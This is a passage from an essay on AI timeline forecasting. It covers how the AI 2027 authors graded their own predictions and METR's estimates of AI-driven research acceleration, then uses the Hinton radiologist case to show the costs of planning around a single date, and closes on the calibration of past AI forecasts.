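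The authors conceded part of the criticism. They apologised for posting a graph that did not match a typical path of their model, and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They kept the curve itself, reasoning that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, so later doublings should come more easily. They also argued that an AI that matched people at everything would have no limit on the length of the tasks it could do.

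Later data has not settled the dispute about the curve's shape. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that real progress was moving at 66% of the pace predicted by the faulty graph, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected path from the same model. The mistake titotal helped expose had made the scenario look slower to come true than it was. But less than a year of data can hardly distinguish the two curves. In the example above, exponential growth produces 2 doublings in the first ten months and accelerating growth produces 2.1. After 30 months, the figures are 6 and 8.7, and the tasks predicted by the accelerating curve are more than six times as long.

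### How the authors marked their own work

In the February 2026 grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half the predicted speed. The overall pace, averaged across categories, was about 0.65. They got 0.75 when they averaged the individual predictions, but trusted that figure less.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

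One of the poor scores came mostly from a revised estimate, and much less from slow growth, one of the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers when the scenario began, so by the end of 2025 the real figure had only reached their original starting point.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the improvement may come from what they counted, since they had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They thought the passages on early 2026, which describe the automation of coding, had held up very well, but the mid-2026 passages had not. China had not "woken up" to AI in the way the story describes, although its best models were about as far behind as predicted. The AI companies'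 security was also worse than in the story. The largest error was in public salience, or how much ordinary people think about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but they suspected they had picked a bad measure.

An event 20 months into the scenario would take about 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and about 33 months at 60%. Kokotajlo used this conversion to estimate that an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027 or early 2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method assumes that events follow the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed. That is doubtful because the scenario describes progress that feeds on itself, so a small early delay can become a large one or disappear.

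Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 in April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and to November 2027 by August. The August update, by Lifland and colleagues, also includes Lifland's own distribution and Brendan Halstead's.

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
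| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters work together and share a model, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. Lifland had pushed his dates later to allow for undiscovered errors in the model. Anyone who reports "the *AI 2027* team's forecast" as one date has to choose whose date to use.

### November 2026: ahead of schedule

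Three months later, the group's message was far more urgent. METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from this, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

This does not contradict the August grading, because the August figure averaged many public indicators, while the November one concerned a single quantity inside a single company. That quantity is central to the scenario, since the whole plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. But METR gave a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale, a doubling gives an AI speed-up of about 1.7, and the bottom of METR's range gives only about 1.2. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential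 RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't easily narrow the range.

The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. One simple method extended the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027. The group also ran its full model, kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, and found a median of February 2027.

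That last result needs the most caution. In August the model had given a speed-up this large a very low probability, so the surviving histories come from its most aggressive settings. If the probability was low because the model's structure is wrong, the surviving histories have the same flaw. The simple extrapolations avoid that problem, but several rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in the company's figures would affect all of those. The forecasters did not simply adopt February, and their overall forecast named only the year.

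Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon do AI research, but they doubt that such an AI would quickly master everything else, because it would need data from fields where results are hard to collect and judge. The AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that matches top experts in every field depends on this second step, which METR's report does not address.

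Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, and it would have had good reason to do so if they had become more productive. In one model he cites, doubling that computing power relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 24% without any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli also disputes the claim that AI makes researchers many times faster. In informal polls at Anthropic, respondents reported speed-ups of up to twelvefold. He calculated that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would do better to fire 98% of its researchers than to give up its best AI models, and he thinks few of its staff would accept that. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which he calculated implies a speed-up of only about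 1.3 times.

The comparison with OpenAI is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to use its best AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. The answers therefore measure only the gain since GPT-5.2, and the gain over having no AI must be larger. METR treated the Anthropic polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli's arguments give good reason to doubt the figure of 1.7, but they don't show that the acceleration isn't real. His point about the second step is stronger, because the new evidence isn't relevant to it.

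*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) took a position in between, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thought it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but he also worried that some people had begun to treat it as the baseline.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The group now forecasts dates for a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues adopted this condition in August 2026, after realising that they had never been clear about it. Their published methods had implied that their forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but they had hardly thought about the question, and some of them had assumed that the forecasts excluded such delays. This makes the group's older forecasts harder to compare with its new ones,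 because changing the condition can itself change the dates.

The condition is reasonable for people who want to know how long they have to act, but it also excludes the future the authors are working for. In November they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took that advice, AI progress would fall years behind the forecast dates, but the forecast could still have been correct.

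On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a separate scenario about that future, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean, Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Its subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of". *AI 2040* recommends a course of action centred on an international agreement to slow AI development, whereas *AI 2027* made a prediction that its authors hoped would prove wrong. The new scenario largely answers Marcus's 2025 objection that *AI 2027* never considered cooperation with China.

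The plan also affected the group's forecasting. Its model now explicitly simulates the leading company's training runs, so the group can estimate how much a policy that limits computing power would delay AI. Readers can compare a future without a slowdown to one with a particular limit. They can learn much less from the model about a delay that nobody chooses, in which companies keep spending but progress slows because researchers lack an idea they need.

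## What harm follows when people plan for one date?

People who plan around a single early date can give up work that would have been useful later, while people who plan around a single late date are unprepared if AI arrives sooner. Nobody has yet seen how either plan turns out for transformative AI, so most of the evidence is arguments and examples. The best-documented case involves a much narrower forecast about AI that reads medical scans.

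### Betting on an early date

People who plan for a single early date will probably neglect work that takes years to produce results. Ord's essay for Forethought lists examples such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD and rising through a large organisation. Quicker projects will usually achieve more over the next three years, but slow ones can grow enormously. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Someone who had been certain in 2016 that AGI would arrive by 2020 would have had little reason to start the field.

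Ord suspects that people working on AI safety now undervalue projects that need five years or more. He sees far more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, but admits that it is hard to know everything people are working on. This is an insider's impression, and projects that nobody starts are hard to count. Ord also gives a reason to favour quick work. Few people work on AI safety today, so an extra person may achieve more now than when the field is larger.

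Governments can also design a policy around a short timeline. Ord's example is American export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022 but also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, China will have had about six years to do so. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13, and Ord thinks the controls may have helped China get ahead.

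This harm is still hypothetical. Even if Ord is right about 2035, the controls could be worthwhile, because slowing a rival in 2028 might be worth facing a stronger one later. China also had other reasons to make its own chips, so the controls can't explain all of its progress. According to Ord, the White House considered the danger while drafting the controls but focused on shorter timelines, so officials seem to have given longer ones too little weight.

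A forecaster who names a year can also lose credibility if that year passes without the predicted event. Ord says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. They may then dismiss everyone who shared the forecaster's concerns, including people who never named a year. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction. If transformative AI then arrived in 2035, the people who had warned about it might have little influence left. So far there are only hints of this, such as headlines that presented Kokotajlo's revised dates as a retreat, and they don't show how much trust anyone lost.

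### Betting on a late date

Ord compares the opposite mistake to that of a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt, so the mayor carries on as if it won't. Ord fears that many government ministers will do the same with AI, choosing whichever credible date suits them when they hear that experts disagree.

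If the chance of an eruption stays at 20% every year, the town has about an even chance of three quiet years in a row (0.8³ is 51%). After three quiet years, the mayor will look sensible and the volcanologists alarmist, but the chance of an eruption in the fourth year will still be 20%. Over five years, the chance of at least one eruption is 67%.

Ord thinks experts are very unlikely to agree about AI until the events are upon us, so governments that wait for agreement will have time only for knee-jerk responses. Sarma and colleagues write that an unprepared country might face dangerous systems released without safeguards, failures in settings where mistakes do serious harm, and confused regulation. They add that if the leaders of the top AI companies are right about the next one to four years, governments would have to do much of their preparation far faster, and events might overtake it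 entirely.

The evidence for this harm is also indirect, since the event being forecast hasn't happened. But the forecasts themselves have moved quickly. An official who planned early in 2026 around Kokotajlo's median of 2030 would have seen much of their expected preparation time disappear by November.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" (The Star, *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025). He said it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, he allowed ten years at most and compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't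 looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, shared the stage with Hinton and that neither objected.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would learn to read scans from his advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how hospitals get paid and how many scans doctors order, and he was not an expert on any of these.

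The advice also made no allowance for AI arriving late. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, specialist training in the UK takes 5.8 years on average. A doctor who started in 2016 would have finished around 2022, with decades of work ahead. That training would have been wasted only if AI had arrived roughly on time and taken over most of the job.

It did neither. An economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. The average salary rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025. The UK had 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed in 2025, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, which expects the gap to reach 40% by 2030 if nobody acts.

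AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed because the workforce kept growing. Workforce growth is a fair test of the advice, but not of Hinton's prediction about AI's ability to read scans. In 2025 he said he had been thinking only of image analysis. He admitted that this focus was too narrow and that he had expected progress too soon, but still thought the general direction was right, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Three-quarters of British radiology departments now use AI. Over half use it to help interpret images, though nearly three-quarters of those say it has had no effect on their workload.

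### Did the forecast put students off?

Several surveys suggest that AI made some medical students avoid radiology. For *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology*, Reeder and Lee surveyed students at 32 medical schools. AI deterred one-sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice. The sample was modest, with 463 responses and only 188 students who ranked radiology in their top three, according to AuntMinnie's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*.

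Other surveys found very different rates. In *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*, a survey of 101 students in São Paulo, 11 of the 26 who had considered radiology had dropped the idea because of AI. But in *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 27 of 281 students said AI would change their choice of specialty, and another 95 said it might. Murphy described one class in which the share of students who thought new technology would limit radiology jobs rose from 50% in 2017 to 71% in 2021.

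However, students may not act as their survey answers suggest. After a Canadian team reported similar anxiety, a medical student named Kush Purohit replied with figures from the American system that matches new doctors to training places. His figures showed that applications to diagnostic radiology were 38.8% higher in 2017–18 than in 2014–15, according to Radiology Business' *AI may cause anxiety, but medical student interest in radiology still growing*. But applications might have risen even more without the students' fears.

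Later figures don't follow a simple pattern either. Judging by the number of training places per applicant published by APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, applicants fell by about a tenth between 2018 and 2020, rose by roughly a third to a peak in 2023, and have fallen since. The table shows the main route into diagnostic radiology, which begins in the second year after medical school. The applicant figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Francis Deng, a radiologist who studies the matching system, in Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), and the rest come from AuntMinnie (2026). The last column is calculated from these figures.

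| Year | Applicants | Places offered | Places filled | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,014 | 1,006 | 1,006 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 1,880 | 1,017 | 1,016 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 1,759 | 1,057 | 1,042 | 1.7 |
| 2026 | 1,741 | 1,083 | 1,066 | 1.6 |

Deng thought AI might explain part of the fall, since recent models that handle both text and images had made students more uncertain. But he also thought fierce competition in earlier years had put off weaker candidates, and expected them to return once they saw that it had eased. APDR's figures suggest a broader decline by 2026, when applicants fell by 3.8% in radiology and by about 6% across all specialties. The fall in radiology applicants began seven years after Hinton spoke and soon after the release of ChatGPT, so new AI systems are a more likely cause than his remark.

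Even if Hinton discouraged students, he probably didn't reduce the number of radiologists. The number of applicants fell every year in the table, but the number of filled places rose. When one student turns away from radiology, another usually takes the place. The number of American applicants would have to fall by a further 38% before it dropped below the number of places. In the UK, the number of applicants per training post rose from about four in 2013 to 11 in 2025. Hinton may have changed who became a radiologist, and some excellent candidates may have gone elsewhere, but we can't tell from these figures.

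The shortage has other well-documented causes, which don't depend on students having lost interest. Americans are getting older, more of them have health insurance, and their doctors order more scans. The RSNA, a society of North American radiologists, also points to early retirements and a lack of federal money for training. It says the number of training places has been relatively flat for 30 years. But a Yale team counted a 33% rise in places between 2010 and 2022, and found that the number of practising radiologists grew by only 12%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

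The harm would have been much larger if training programmes had followed Hinton's advice. They offered about 1,100 places a year at the time, so five years without new trainees would have left the country with about 5,500 fewer radiologists. That is one in seven of the 38,306 the Yale team counted in 2022 (Radiology Business, *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*). Replacing them would have taken many more years.

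British hospitals provide clearer evidence of harm, but that harm came from neglecting an ordinary staffing forecast. In 2020 Mike Richards estimated that England's health service would need 2,000 more radiologists by 2025, but it added fewer than half that many. About four-fifths of the doctors who run radiology departments now know of patients whose condition worsened because staff shortages caused delays. The Royal College of Radiologists largely blames poor planning and tight budgets. English hospitals must pay half the yearly cost of each training post, and 38% of British radiology departments had a hiring freeze in 2025.

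AI could still displace radiologists. Gans calls them a canary in a coal mine that is still "well and truly alive", which makes him more confident that AI won't displace people in other jobs. But the fact that radiologists have kept their jobs so far doesn't show that they or other workers will keep them later. In May 2026 the head of New York City's public hospitals suggested that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it. Hu (2026), a trainee radiologist who has also worked as an AI engineer, disagreed and expected human doctors to remain pivotal for 10 to 20 years.

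AI could turn the shortage of radiologists into a surplus. The UK has about 68% of the radiology consultants it needs, and they spend 48% of their time reporting on scans. If AI took over all the reporting, the country would need only 52% as many consultants as it does now, which is fewer than it already has. This is a rough calculation that ignores the extra scans doctors might order if reports became cheap. Anyone planning a radiology career should therefore take both a shortage and a surplus seriously.

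The same applies to forecasts that extend the shortage far into the future. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* reports a projection by researchers at a health policy institute that the United States would have 47,119 radiologists in 2055, or 52,591 if training expanded. They expected the shortage to last that long unless somebody acted. In Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*, Ned Holman, a radiologist in Alaska, objected that nobody knows what technologies may arise in 30 years. A medical school that relied on this projection alone could train too many radiologists, the opposite of Hinton's mistake.

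### A book that nearly went unwritten

Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He wrote it anyway, and has since met many people who say it inspired them to work on those threats. Afterwards he thought there wasn't enough time for another book. In 2026 he concluded that he had given this argument too much weight.

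It takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish a book and for readers to respond to it. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. Even if its arrival would make the book worthless, the book's expected value is still 80% of what it would be if he ignored AI. Ord had treated the early date as certain, and so had counted the book as worth nothing.

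The result depends on the forecast. On Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, a five-year project would have kept only about half its value, and his later forecasts would leave it with less. His milestone also differs from Ord's, and some projects would still be useful after it. But even at half its value, a slow project may still be the best choice if the next best option is much worse.

Ord's story is an anecdote about one philosopher with an unusual job, so it can't show how many people have made similar choices. The medical student surveys measure career choices, but they concern AI that reads scans rather than AGI, and they rely on students' own reports. To measure the effect of AGI forecasts on education or savings, researchers would have to follow people over time and compare those who came to expect AGI soon with similar people who didn't. Even then, they would have to separate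 the effect of the forecasts from the effect of the AI products people were already using.

The stakes for an individual depend on how easily they can reverse the decision. A student who takes a year off can usually return, but someone who spends their retirement savings at 40 because they expect AGI by 45 can't easily replace them. Someone who ignores AI can also lose years training for work that no longer exists when they qualify.

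### Is too little preparation worse than too much?

Many people accept that the date is uncertain but still want to plan for an early one, because they think preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues present both sides of this argument. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the damage could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started in the 2020s will have paid early for expert staff, monitoring and ways of testing AI systems, all of which would be useful anyway.

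Critics of early preparation reply that excessive caution also does harm, which is easier to overlook. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present problems. Badly designed rules could burden start-ups more than large companies, restrict open-source software and block uses of AI that defend people against attack. They could also discourage research, and "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". Taken to extremes, the case for preparing early would justify almost any expense, because its supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe.

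Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are considering different actions. The first side counts cheap preparations that would be useful whenever AI arrived, while the second counts restrictions that could do harm if they were premature or poorly designed. Both can be right, because the harm from preparing too much depends on the preparation. Closing radiology training in 2016, for example, would have been a way of preparing for AI, but it would have done far more harm than continuing to train radiologists.

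A government needn't believe in early AGI to hire people who can test AI systems. A modest chance of early arrival is reason enough when hiring them costs little and their work has other uses. But this reasoning isn't enough to determine how strict regulation should be or how much to spend, which depends on how large the harms are and whether the measures would prevent them. Sarma and colleagues don't quantify the losses on either side. They recommend looking for actions that work reasonably well whenever AI arrives.

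They also point out that a failure to prepare is easy to see and to blame on someone, while the downsides of caution are spread out and delayed. That is true after a disaster, but the reverse is often true beforehand, when the mayor's voters can see the price of an evacuation plan but not the eruption. Officials may therefore do too little until a disaster happens and then overreact.

How much weight the argument deserves also depends on who hears it. A ministry with no AI experts could gain a lot by hiring its first few. A research group that has already committed all its work to the next two years would gain much less from another urgent project, and might do better to start one that takes ten years.

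## Which outcomes did past AI forecasts fail to allow for?

Suppose a forecaster names 2035 as the most likely date for some achievement, and it happens in 2028. If the forecast also gave a one-in-five chance to the years before 2030, anyone who read all of it had reason to prepare. If the forecast was "2035, give or take two years", it gave the real outcome almost no chance. Both central dates are seven years late, but the second forecast would do far more harm to someone who relied on it. People who look back at AI forecasts often compare only the central dates, which hides this difference.

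### Human-level AI within a generation

The founders of AI expected it to progress much faster than it did. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Neither gave a probability, but their wording left very little room for slower progress.

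In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' dates were much like non-experts', though they should have differed if the experts had known something useful about the timing. Predictions that had already failed were also much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

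Later surveys asked researchers for probabilities. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. In the 2023 survey with the 2047 median, reported by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027. If that happened in 2027, the median would be twenty years late, but the researchers would not have ruled it out. The median was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and a shift that large suggests the earlier forecast gave too little weight to rapid progress.

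### Mathematics came decades early

In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By late November, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) included the Riemann hypothesis among its examples of problems solved with substantial help from AI.

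The median was 28 years too late, but we can't tell from it how much chance the researchers gave to 2026. For a rough estimate, suppose they thought AI had the same chance of succeeding in each year, given that it hadn't succeeded yet. An even chance over 29 and a half years then works out at 2.3% a year, or about 4% for the 21 months it took. The real figure depends on the shape of their distributions. Even the median depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's few answers and combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* But unless the researchers gave the first few years an unusually high chance, they came close to ruling out what happened.

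They may also have got the order of events wrong. The 2054 median is seven years later than the 2023 survey's median for machines that beat people at every task. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the surveys as very similar from year to year, so the two medians can be loosely compared. The comparison suggests that many researchers expected solving a famous open problem to be one of the last things AI would manage, but AI solved one while it was still worse than people at plenty of ordinary work.

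Forecasters who answered later did only somewhat better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on monthly surveys of experts and the public, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If forecasts are marked simply as right or wrong, that one was right. But spread evenly in the same way, it comes to about 6% a year, so it gave little warning of what happened in 2026. Todd gave 7% for the period to December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

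Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the result. He did so in July 2025, and Todd recalls that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Other sceptics had treated such a result as a distant warning sign. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, remembers that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved a Millennium problem. He complains that people now just pick a new sign to wait for. The complaint is fair about anyone who does this, because a test can't count against them if they change it after AI passes.

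Forecasters had earlier underestimated AI's progress in competition mathematics. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42.

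AI Forecast Ledger counts the medal as a hit for Yudkowsky, who had bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano about it. But Yudkowsky had committed only to a chance above 16%, against Christiano's 8%, and hadn't said that it would happen. His forecast was better than the superforecasters' because it gave the real outcome at least seven times as much probability.

### Todd marks his own forecasts

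Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for company hype. That August he joined the expert panel and made formal forecasts, which he says he rushed somewhat. He scored them in October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Inside Todd's interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
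| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 | No |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | No |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Todd: 6 hours; most others: 3 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 | On course, he thought |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% | Yes |
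| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd: $225 billion | $100 billion by July for OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, he thought |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030, so AI was more than three years ahead of his forecast. He was still more optimistic than most of the panel.

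The panel was also slow to adjust its forecasts of task lengths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median forecasts for the end of the year were only 3 to 3.5 hours. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

Superforecasters had also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but on Todd's numbers they passed that by July. Even *AI 2027*, whose forecasts have been somewhat too fast overall, forecast only $38 billion for its largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The July total may be too high, since AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. But if OpenAI's revenue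 was about $50 billion, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November, the combined total would still be well above $90 billion.

Todd blames his low benchmark forecasts on two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how much progress a small rise in a low score represents. On the curve he now uses, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the first more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

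The claim in Todd's title that "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong. In a different survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Todd had predicted a lower score for a year later. The same forecasters were about right on a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on benchmarks overall, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. So some people had the fast outcome near the middle of their distributions, while Todd had it outside his interval.

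### Wrong in the middle or too narrow

Todd counts three of his five outcomes as inside his intervals, and says his forecasts for the other two were much too slow. Whether three out of five is a bad result depends on how wide the intervals were meant to be. It would be about right for 50% intervals. For 80% intervals we'd expect four, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer about 26% of the time. Three would start to look suspicious only with 90% intervals, where the same forecaster would get three or fewer about 8% of the time.

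Those percentages assume that the five errors are independent, which they probably aren't. The two benchmark misses share the causes that Todd describes, so they are closer to one mistake than two. His 7% forecast for the mathematics result is even harder to judge, because events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen. It looks worse beside the other two misses, but it probably shares their causes.

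A wrong median and a narrow interval also need different corrections. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes, with as many misses above the intervals as below them. If the errors follow a bell curve, the forecaster should make the intervals about one and a half times as wide and leave the medians alone. If all the misses are on one side, it is better to start by moving the medians, because wider intervals would catch more of the misses but also add unneeded room on the other side. Todd says he corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

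Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to reconsider her forecast within two months. On 14 January 2026, the best AI that METR had measured could complete five-hour software tasks half the time. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she expected that limit to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, METR estimated it at 12 hours for a newer model.

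No result had yet fallen outside Cotra's range, but one more doubling would bring AI to her median with most of the year still to go. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach roughly 70 hours by the end of December. She therefore had good reason to think her forecast was much too low before anyone could score it. But the new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It can take a long time to prove that a forecast got the trend wrong, particularly when the test has few tasks hard enough for the newest models.

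### Where forecasters expected too much

Company leaders mostly made the opposite mistake. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this probably wasn't true even at Anthropic. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, so Todd's rule works tolerably well if Amodei meant companies like his own, but not if he meant all the code in the world.

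AI Forecast Ledger is much harsher, marking four of its five settled forecasts as missed. The four are Hinton's on radiologists, Amodei's on code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably not the most careful ones, so its score is weak evidence of how well company leaders forecast in general. Predictions like these also tend to come without probabilities, so we can tell that they were early but not how much room the forecasters privately left for delay.

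Some companies did meet their targets on time. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met it by its own measurements. The paper defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026), the company reported in November that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That is impressive, but few managers would consider an intern ready for work lasting days if the intern needed help with more than half of such tasks. OpenAI also had advantages that other forecasters lack, because it set the target, built the system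 and measured the result.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress on tests and overestimated it elsewhere. An analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that entrants in an earlier forecasting tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Revenue has since been an exception to the overestimates. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. One reason for the delay may be that when one step of a job gets faster, work piles up at the next. *The Wire* mentions a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

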